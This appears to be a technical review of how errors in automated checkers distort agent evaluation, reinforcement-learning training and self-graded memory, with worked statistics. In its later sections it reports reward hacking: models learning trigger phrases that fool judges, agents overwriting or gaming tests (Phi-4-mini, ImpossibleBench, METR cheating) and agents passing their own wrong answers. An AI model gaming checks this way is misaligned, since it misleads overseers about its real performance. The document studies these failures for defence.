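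Researchers can use simulation to include the audit's uncertainty in the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers. In the audit, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled the papers and these audit results 10,000 times and recalculated the corrected rate each time. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a similar calculation gave an interval that included zero for the corrected difference between two experimental conditions, so the paper did not treat that difference as a main finding.

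Sometimes the labelled attempts alone give a better estimate than the correction does. In the example, 60 of the 200 labelled attempts succeeded, a success rate of 30%, plus or minus about 6 points. This range is narrower than the corrected one, even though the correction used 1,000 more attempts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and found that for every judge, human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than the correction did.

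Another method, PPI++, starts from the success rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the pass rates on unlabelled and labelled attempts. The fraction is close to zero if the checker is poor. In the example, PPI++ would narrow the range to about 5 points either way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data with 10% of the comparisons labelled. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them nearly useless, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. These 90% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

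PPI++ needs a labelled sample drawn from the same mix of attempts as the unlabelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work if the agent's success rate changes, provided that *a* and *r* stay the same. Reusing one audit of a checker for every new agent therefore depends on *a* and *r* being the same for each agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison less accurate. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, and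 the true difference was well outside the confidence interval. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

### How many labels an audit needs

The precision of the estimate for *a*, the share of failures that the checker wrongly passes, depends on the number of labelled failures, not the total number of labels. If the checker passes none of 60 labelled failures, *a* could still be about 5%, because the chance of seeing no wrong passes at that rate is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. In general, if the checker passes none of *n* labelled failures, the 95% upper limit for *a* is roughly 3/*n*.

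| Labelled failures | Highest plausible *a* if none passed | Plausible range for *a* if a quarter passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 11–47% |
| 60 | 5% | 16–37% |
| 140 | 2% | 19–33% |
| 300 | 1% | 20–30% |

A limit of 5% is too high for hard tasks. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the checker has an *a* of 5% and an *r* of 10%, slightly more than half of the checker's passes are wrong.

Failures are also harder to collect from a strong agent. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time produces 60 failures in about 86 attempts, while one that succeeds 84% of the time needs about 375. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten successes and ten failures, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label. It is generally better to label more failures than successes when few attempts pass or when *a* is higher than *r*.

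A developer who only wants to know the precision of a pass can save effort by labelling a random sample of passes. But the result applies only while the agent's success rate stays about the same, and it doesn't give *a* or *r*.

### When a verdict is good enough to act on

How precise a verdict has to be depends on what the agent does with it. Suppose that acting on a correct verdict gains *g*, acting on a wrong one costs *h*, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If the verdict is right with probability *v*, acting gains *vg* and loses (1 − *v*)*h* on average. It therefore pays only if *vg* is greater than (1 − *v*)*h*, which means that

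*v* > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

This is the *break-even precision*. It follows from the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) sets out for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and *The threshold model revisited* credits the classic medical version to Pauker and Kassirer.

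If a retry is cheap, it can be worthwhile even when most fail verdicts are wrong. Suppose an attempt costs $1, a working patch is worth $20, and a retry repairs one in five failures. Retrying after a correct fail verdict gains $3 on average, because a one-in-five chance of $20 is worth $4 and the attempt costs $1. Retrying after a wrong fail verdict loses $1, as long as the agent keeps the original patch. Retrying therefore breaks even when the precision of fail verdicts, the share that are correct, is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. In the example with a 45% pass rate, about 94% of fail verdicts are correct, so the retry is clearly worthwhile.

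An agent may need much more reliable verdicts when it uses them to decide which rules to store. Suppose it will use a rule on 100 later tasks. If the rule comes from a real success, it produces four more successes, but if it comes from a false pass, it causes 20 more failures. The break-even precision is 20/(4 + 20), or 83%. At a precision of 62%, storing the rule would lead to about five fewer successes on average.

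Using the rule on 1,000 tasks instead of 100 would not change the 83% break-even precision, because the gain and the harm would both be ten times larger. The expected loss would rise to about 52 successes, though, which makes a more careful check easier to justify. If the developer could detect and delete a harmful rule after ten uses, the rule would cause two extra failures instead of 20. The break-even precision would then fall to 33%, and the same checker would be good enough.

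Without such early detection, the developer needs a better checker. If the success rate is 31% and *r* stays at 10%, *a* would have to fall from 25% to about 8% for precision to reach 83%. To show at 95% confidence that a new checker meets this limit, the developer would need at least 36 labelled failures, and 36 would be enough only if the checker rejected all of them.

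## Training a model on verdicts that contain errors

In training, each batch of verdicts changes the model's weights, and the checker then judges the updated model's next attempts. Over thousands of rounds, the checker's errors can cancel out or build up. Which happens depends less on how many errors the checker makes than on whether they are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

### A wrong verdict in a group of eight

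As in the Astropy example, GRPO reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest of their group. Standard GRPO calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average verdict from the attempt's verdict, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the verdicts vary.

Suppose three of eight attempts at a problem are correct. With a perfect checker, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the checker also passes one wrong attempt, the four passing attempts each have an advantage of +1 and the four failing ones −1. Training then reinforces that wrong attempt as strongly as each correct one, and reinforces the correct ones less than it would with a perfect checker.

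A false pass has a larger effect on a problem the model can't solve yet. Eight wrong attempts should give no training signal, but if the checker passes one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. When *a* is 5%, about a third of groups of eight wrong attempts contain at least one false pass.

The effects of these false passes largely cancel over many groups if the errors are random, because each one reinforces a different wrong answer, but they add up if the checker keeps passing the same kind of wrong answer.

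### Random errors weaken the signal

Cai and colleagues assume that the checker passes every failed attempt with the same probability *a* and rejects every successful one with the same probability *r*. If the true outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

average reward = (1 − *a* − *r*) × true outcome + *a*.

The audited checker in the previous section accepted 25% of failed attempts (*a*) and rejected 10% of successful ones (*r*), so failures earn 0.25 on average and successes earn 0.90. Comparing attempts within a group removes the constant *a* and leaves a gap of 0.65 between success and failure, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. This gap is Youden's *J*, the same factor that shrinks the measured difference between two agents.

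As long as *a* + *r* is below 1, successes get a higher average reward than failures, so training still moves the model toward succeeding more often. The signal is weaker, though, so the model needs more attempts to learn the same amount.

This argument depends on *a* and *r* being the same for every attempt. If a checker passes one kind of wrong answer 95% of the time, that kind gets more reward than a correct answer, even if the average *a* across all failures is 25%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for real checkers. They recommend making the checker more robust, as well as correcting for its average error rates, when superficial features of the text predict the verdict.

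### The threshold at *a* + *r* = 1

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what the same assumption implies over a whole training run. Let *w* be the probability that the model answers a particular problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their analysis, with many attempts and small updates, *w* changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *a* + *r* is below 1, wrong answers become rarer. At exactly 1, the verdicts give no direction, and above 1, training makes wrong answers more common. The equation also shows that a model that never solves a problem (*w* = 1) can't start learning it, because there is no correct attempt to reinforce.

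Rad and colleagues predict that noise below the threshold slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. Training with a checker whose *J* is 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with some of the test suite's verdicts flipped at random. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training, and the table shows how that changed after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

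| *a* | *r* | *a* + *r* | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.3 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The observed threshold matches the theoretical one. Raising *a* from 50% to 60% turned a small gain into an almost complete loss of ability.

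The experiment gives weaker support to "rate, not fate". The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues don't claim to know whether those runs would have caught up. A developer with a fixed budget gets a worse model either way. Many developers also add a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from moving far from its original version. With this penalty, the accuracy predicted by the equations settles at a level that depends on *J*, so longer training would not remove the effect of the noise.

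The two rows with *a* + *r* = 0.7 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. One possible explanation from the equation is that verdicts vary much less when passes are rare, and dividing by the smaller *σ* makes each pass count for more. On a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of successes passes only 4% of attempts, while one that accepts 70% of failures passes 74%. By this calculation, the model should learn about 2.3 times as fast from the checker that rejects too much. The actual advantage was smaller, perhaps because most groups of eight would contain no passes with that checker.

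### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows *a* and *r* can adjust the rewards. In Cai and colleagues' *backward correction*, each verdict becomes

corrected reward = (verdict − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

This applies the correction for pass rates to a single verdict. With the audited checker, a pass becomes 1.15 and a fail becomes −0.38, so the corrected values average 1 over true successes and 0 over true failures. But the correction divides by *a* + *r* − 1, so when *a* + *r* is close to 1, it magnifies both random variation and any mistake in the estimated error rates.

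The *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only *r*. It multiplies the update from each passing attempt by *r* and the update from each failing attempt by *r* − 1. With an *r* of 10%, these weights are 0.1 and −0.9. A true success passes nine times out of ten, so its weights average zero. A true failure's weights average −0.65. The model therefore learns by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

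Neither correction has any effect if the developer feeds the new numbers into standard GRPO. Both replace the 1 for a pass and the 0 for a fail with two other numbers, but GRPO's subtraction and division then produce the same advantages as before. In a group with three passes, each pass has an advantage of +1.29 with or without the correction. Similarly, a day that is two standard deviations warmer than average in Celsius is also two standard deviations warmer in Fahrenheit.

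Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation, and for the forward correction they don't subtract the group average either. If the error rates are constant, uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average, and the corrections mainly change the size of the updates. So some of the improvement over ordinary GRPO could come from changing the normalisation rather than from knowing the error rates.

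To estimate *r* during training, they use an *appeals* process. A rule-based checker judges every answer, and the system sends a random sample of the rejected ones to TinyV, the small language model that rechecks rejections. Suppose the rules pass 300 answers and reject 700, and the system appeals 70 of those. If TinyV overturns five, the system estimates 50 false rejections in total, so *r* is about 50/350, or 14%. The system averages these estimates over recent steps because *r* can change as the model learns. The method assumes that every answer the rules pass is correct and that TinyV is right about the appeals. If TinyV accepts wrong answers, the estimate of *r* will usually be too high.

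In experiments with artificial noise (*a* of 10% and *r* of 20%), both corrections brought the models' mathematics scores close to those from noise-free training. The forward correction worked almost as well when the estimate of *r* was wrong by up to ten percentage points. The backward correction got worse when the estimated rates were too high.

Cai and colleagues then trained four models on the verdicts of real checkers. The table shows the average score, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

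| Model | Before training | Rules only | LLM judge only | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction had the best average for every model, but it beat the plain rules by only 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking rejected answers without the correction did worse than the rules alone for three of the four models. Training on the LLM judge's verdicts produced the lowest scores in every case and left the Llama model worse than before training.

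In a harder test, *r* depended on the format of the answer. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and passed 20% of wrong answers in all of them. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, although the threshold rule would predict slow improvement because a correct answer was still more likely to pass than a wrong one in every format. The score rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. Keeping *a* + *r* below 1 therefore does not guarantee improvement when the errors follow a pattern.

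### How much noise training tolerates

Other experiments show that some models can learn from very noisy verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* describes one by Lv, Xie and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and it reached 75.9% with correct rewards. When the rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, where *a* + *r* reaches 1, the model stopped learning.

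But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on only 30% of the questions, so models differ in how much noise they can tolerate. At that level *a* + *r* is 0.6, and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

The distribution of errors within a group of attempts also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than two points, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a group of eight wrong attempts gives no signal if all its verdicts flip together, but pushes the model towards a wrong answer if only one flips. Most real checkers judge each attempt separately, so the more harmful individual errors may also be more common.

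Training settings also affect the result. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a KL penalty and without *clipping*, GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update. With these settings, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. In a short follow-up test, restoring clipping recovered about six points.

Errors that the checker shares with the model are harder to correct than random ones. Zhu and Kang created wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, so the checker rewarded the model for repeating them. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the references helped. The forward correction failed even with the true error rates, because these errors depended on the question.

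These results may not carry over to agents. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies of checkers for long agent tasks.

### Improvement under random rewards

If a coin toss decides each verdict, half of the failures pass and half of the successes fail, so *a* + *r* is exactly 1 and the model should learn nothing. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and even rewarding the model for matching wrong answers raised it by more than 24.

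The gains depended on the model and the benchmark. In *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping, which limits updates to the model. Clipping can reinforce a way of working that the model already strongly favours, even if the rewards contain no information. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing text that resembles code, and this habit happens to help it with mathematics. Rad and colleagues' equation leaves out the effect of clipping because it is negligible when updates are small enough.

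Several later papers question this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* reports that *Exploration vs Exploitation* also considers the clipping bias too small to act as a training signal and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Another possibility is that the model remembered the answers. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with meaningless rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

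Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu point out that results after training should at least beat what the original model can do with a better prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the *Spurious Rewards* researchers, reports that adding an irrelevant text to the prompt, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

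The effect also depends on how far a model's original training has progressed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied random rewards to versions of an OLMo 2 model saved at different stages. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards, but some runs that started from middle-stage versions reached high accuracy with random rewards.

These explanations aren't mutually exclusive. The studies used different prompts, settings and models, but they agree that a model can improve during training even if the verdicts contain no information about which attempts were right. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the checker works. Developers can measure how much of the gain comes from the verdicts by comparing the run with a control that uses random rewards, preferably on more than one model family and on problems newer than the models.

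### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A model can learn to cause a checker's errors if they depend on what it writes, but not if they are random. Suppose a checker passes 95% of failures that begin with a certain phrase and 21% of all others. If one failure in 20 begins that way, an audit before training will measure *a* as about 25%. But a wrong answer with the phrase gets an average reward of 0.95, while a correct answer without it gets 0.90, so training makes the phrase more common. Once half of the failures contain it, *a* is 58%, although the checker has not changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low by the end.

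Egashira and colleagues deliberately built flaws like this into a checker and trained models on arithmetic tasks with it. The checker was accurate except that it passed any answer with a particular trigger. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a model trained without the flaw solved 85.6% of the problems on its first attempt, while a model trained with the word "python" as the trigger solved 0.6%. When the trigger was beginning the answer with "Certainly", the model stopped improving at 64.3%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

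The damage depended on how much the trigger increased the reward and how often the model produced it before training. A flaw that nobody notices in an audit can still ruin a training run if the model occasionally produces the trigger and the trigger nearly always increases the reward.

LLM judges have flaws of this kind even when no one plants them. Zhao and colleagues found that single symbols and stock openings raised the average *a* to 80.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, 66.8% for a Qwen judge, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When they trained a model with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In *AdvJudge-Zero*, which also used an LLM judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

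A fixed program can have the same weakness if it checks only part of the task. Helff and colleagues asked models to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output gave the right labels, so the models learned to list the labels one by one. After about 250 training steps, the reward kept rising while the models' real performance levelled off.

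Researchers saw this pattern before RLVR became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained small models to imitate the scores of a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They then optimised a language model against the small models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose at first and then fell. The small models scored ordinary answers reasonably well, but optimisation produced unusual answers that they overrated.

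Few studies have directly measured how a checker's errors change during training. Zhou and colleagues gave an LLM checker no reference answers and tested it on solutions from increasingly capable models. Its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. None of the models were trained on the checker's verdicts, so the rise came from more convincing mistakes. Training on those verdicts could raise the rate further, because the model could also adapt to the checker.

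A model does not always learn to exploit a systematic error. Zhang trained a model on programming problems with incomplete tests, which inflated the training reward by about eight points. Accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. Tests that miss a particular edge case let some wrong programs through, but they may not give the model a simple trick that works on many problems.

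Developers have several partial defences against the errors a model can learn to trigger. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using it on every tenth step let the model that had stopped improving recover. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a complete collapse, and the model still kept producing the trigger. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports that retraining the judge on the symbols that had fooled it prevented all the collapses in its tests, but a new search found other symbols that made the judge accept between 9% and 31% of wrong answers.

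### Agents that manipulate their tests

An agent that can edit files and run commands has more ways to get a false pass than a model that only writes an answer. It may be able to read the expected result, detect which inputs the tests use or overwrite the tests. Wu and Tang studied Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, in a setup where it could modify the program that checked its code. Its early attempts to manipulate the checker failed and it went back to solving the problems, but it later tried again and succeeded. By the end, it manipulated the checker in 99.9% of its attempts at a problem and solved the problem in only 1.2%. This happened most easily when the model could earn little reward by solving the problems, so very hard training tasks carry an extra risk.

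A model can also learn to manipulate tests from examples. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of manipulation. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to manipulate the tests within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Developers who select training examples by verdict alone may include such solutions, because a successful manipulation receives a passing verdict.

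*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily finished models do this. Its coding tasks have tests that contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass means it put the tests ahead of the instructions. Leading models passed some tasks, for example by changing the tests or writing code that recognised particular inputs. In a later benchmark by Thaman, which *Checking the Checkers* reviews, 13 leading models exploited the scoring program in between 0% and 22.3% of cases. Making the environment harder to manipulate reduced the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

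How an evaluator counts attempts that involve cheating can largely determine the result. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, though it does not consider these figures robust. Training an agent on verdicts that count cheating as success would reward the agent for cheating.

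### Teaching with a judge's written feedback

A judge can also explain what went wrong, which gives the model more to learn from than a pass or a fail. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in multi-step tasks, where GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Its method, SERL, uses a recent copy of the model as a teacher. After an attempt, the teacher receives feedback that the agent didn't have during the attempt and calculates how likely the teacher would have been to take each action. If the feedback makes an action more likely, that action gets a larger reward in a successful attempt or a smaller penalty in a failed one.

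The verdict still determines whether training encourages or discourages an action. The feedback mainly changes the strength of that effect, within fixed limits. The feedback applies to the agent's actions rather than its reasoning, and its influence fades as training goes on.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. In some versions of the training, a language model read each attempt and wrote the feedback. The table shows success rates after training.

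| Feedback the teacher receives | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| The environment's response to each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Written feedback from Kimi-K2.6 | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| The same, with a successful attempt for comparison | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Written feedback from Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| The same, with a successful attempt for comparison | 76.7% | 68.8% |

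Feedback from Kimi-K2.6, a much stronger model, helped a great deal. Feedback from Qwen2.5-7B made little difference on ALFWorld and gave a smaller gain on WebShop. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen couldn't read the longer WebShop attempts in full, since it can process only about an eighth as much text at once. The two judges also differ in general ability, so the experiment doesn't show which difference explains the results. The environment's responses, such as an error message or a changed page, worked about as well as the best written feedback and required no judge.

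Training on feedback without the verdict worked poorly. A method that trained the model to imitate a teacher with access to the environment's responses, but did not use the reward to set the direction of updates, reached only 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on WebShop. In SERL, a weak judge's mistakes do limited harm because they mostly affect the size of an update, though they can still mislead the model slightly because SERL also includes a small amount of direct imitation. SERL does not protect against a false pass, where the verdict accepts a failed attempt. Training then reinforces the actions in that attempt, and the feedback only determines which ones it reinforces most.

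## Memory scored by the agent's own judgement

False passes can also build up in an agent's memory, even if its weights never change. When a task has no tests or reference answer, many memory systems have the model grade its own attempts. Asadolahi and colleagues studied what happens to the memory when those grades are too generous.

### How a wrong memory gains influence

In the loop they studied, the agent finishes a task and stores an *episode*, which consists of the task, the answer and a score. The model sets the score itself, without seeing the correct answer. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves some earlier episodes and copies them into the model's instructions. It then stores the new task, answer and score as another episode.

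Some systems use the score to help choose which episodes the agent sees, so a generous score can give a wrong episode more influence. Suppose 10 of 100 equally relevant episodes are wrong, and the chance of retrieving an episode is proportional to e^(2 × score). If the wrong episodes score 0 and the correct ones score 1, the wrong ones make up about 1.5% of retrievals. If the model gives every episode a score of 1, they make up 10%.

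Other systems retrieve episodes by similarity alone, so inflated scores don't affect which ones they retrieve. But the model also receives the score, and may be more likely to copy an episode marked as a success than one marked as a failure. Asadolahi and colleagues use *Echo Gap* to mean the combination of inflated scores on wrong memories and greater reuse of the most inflated ones.

### How often models pass their own mistakes

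To measure the inflation, the researchers had three models answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4-mini passed 54%, and the larger GPT-5.4, a leading model of early 2026, passed 41%. These false acceptance rates (*a*) each have a margin of error of about five percentage points. They can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers did not establish the correct answers in the same way for all three.

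A much larger share of the trusted memories were wrong. In one collection of 300 memories from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model had marked 144 answers as correct, but only 15 of those were correct. The questions were so hard for the model that even a moderate *a* would have filled the memory with errors. The counts also imply that the model marked at least 45% of its wrong answers as correct, so the 31% figure can't describe this collection.

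Lowering all the scores doesn't help the system tell correct memories from wrong ones. If a correct memory and a wrong one both have a score of 1, any formula that uses only the score will give both the same result. The system needs further evidence about each memory.

### What a second checker has to add

A second checker is the obvious source of that evidence, but even an accurate one is useless if it misses the same wrong answers that the agent trusts. Suppose an agent has stored 30 wrong answers and trusts 10 of them. Two checkers with the same *a* each catch 20 of the 30. The first misses exactly the 10 that the agent trusts, so it corrects none of them. The second makes mistakes unrelated to the agent's, so it catches about 7 of the 10 and improves the memory.

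Asadolahi and colleagues state this as a two-part condition. The second checker's scores must correlate strongly with the true outcomes, and its errors (score minus true outcome) must correlate only weakly with the errors in the agent's own grades. They call this condition the *Error-Independence Assumption*, but a developer can test it by measuring both correlations on a labelled sample before using the checker.

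They derive the condition for a system that moves each stored score part of the way towards the second checker's score. Let *β* be the proportion of the self-grade's error that the second checker repeats on average. Let *V* be the variance of the self-grade's errors and *N* the variance of the checker's other errors. With the best step size, the correction reduces *V* by

(1 − *β*)²*V*² / [(1 − *β*)²*V* + *N*].

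If *N* equals *V*, a checker that repeats none of the self-grade's error removes half the variance. A checker that repeats half the error removes a fifth of the variance, and one that repeats all the error removes none.

The researchers then tried several checkers on the 300 memories. In the table, the first column of figures should be high and the second close to zero. The last column shows how much the correlation between the stored scores and the truth changed from its original value of 0.22.

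| Second checker | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the self-grade's | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
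| Checker that retrieves outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |
| The true labels, for comparison | 1.00 | 0 | +0.75 |

The larger GPT models' ratings matched the truth more closely than the smallest one's, but their errors also had more in common with Claude's. One likely reason is that models from different companies learn from similar text and so overrate the same false answers. A correlation of 0.3 somewhat overstates this overlap. A checker can only overrate a wrong answer or underrate a right one, so even two checkers that err independently will have somewhat correlated errors.

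Voting didn't help, because the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even the best weighting of their votes, fitted using the true labels, had a correlation of only 0.42 with the truth.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports the same problem with a larger panel. The errors of its nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that *k* such judges are worth is about

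*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391],

which gives 2.18 for nine judges. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set.

The retrieval checker did far better because it had information that the other checkers lacked. A model that misremembers a date may repeat the mistake when it grades the answer, but a document containing the date doesn't depend on the model's memory. The gain also depended on which scores the system lowered, not on how many. With the retrieval checker, it lowered the scores of 123 of the 144 trusted memories, but none of the 15 that were correct. Lowering 123 scores at random affected about 13 of the correct memories and made the scores less accurate than before.

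The experiment can't show how much of this success came from independence rather than accuracy, because no checker tested was accurate and also shared the model's errors. Independence alone is not enough. When the check was to ask the same model repeatedly, its errors were almost unrelated to the self-grade's, but its verdicts barely correlated with whether the answer was correct. Factual questions also suit retrieval unusually well, whereas for many agent tasks no document contains the answer.

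### How wrong memories could multiply

If wrong memories cause new mistakes, and the agent passes some of those mistakes, the memory can get worse over time. Asadolahi and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and *e* the agent's error rate on new tasks. The agent makes more mistakes when more of its memories are wrong:

*e* = *e*₀ + *κp*.

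Here *e*₀ is the error rate with clean memories, and *κ* measures how strongly wrong memories affect the agent. The agent then grades its new answers, and the share of wrong answers among those that pass becomes the next *p*:

next *p* = *ea* / [*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

This second formula is one minus the precision of a pass.

They estimated the values from an agent working on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent answers each question by writing an SQL query, and the benchmark compares the result with that of a reference query. The agent was wrong 32% of the time when none of the memories it retrieved were trusted but wrong, and 61% when all of them were. A straight line fitted to the data gave a *κ* of 0.38. The agent's self-grades had an *a* of 76% and an *r* of 10%.

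If the agent starts with no wrong memories, it gets 32% of tasks wrong, and 28% of the answers it passes are wrong. With those answers stored as memories, its error rate rises to 43%, and 39% of the answers it passes next are wrong. That share, *p*, reaches 43% in the following round and then approaches 45%, at which point the agent gets 49% of tasks wrong. The observed share of wrong memories on BIRD was 42%.

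A stricter checker would slow this process at its source. The table, calculated from the same formulas, shows the value *p* settles at for different values of *a*. The second column sets *κ* to zero, which removes the effect of memory on later errors.

| False acceptance rate *a* | Wrong share without feedback | Wrong share with feedback | Agent's error rate with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 28% | 45% | 49% |
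| 50% | 21% | 30% | 43% |
| 30% | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 34% |

Feedback raises the share of wrong memories by 17 points when *a* is 76%, but by less than half a point when *a* is 10%. The memory doesn't become entirely wrong in any of these cases. With the BIRD error rates, that would happen only if *κ* were at least 0.68, and an agent with only wrong memories would then always fail.

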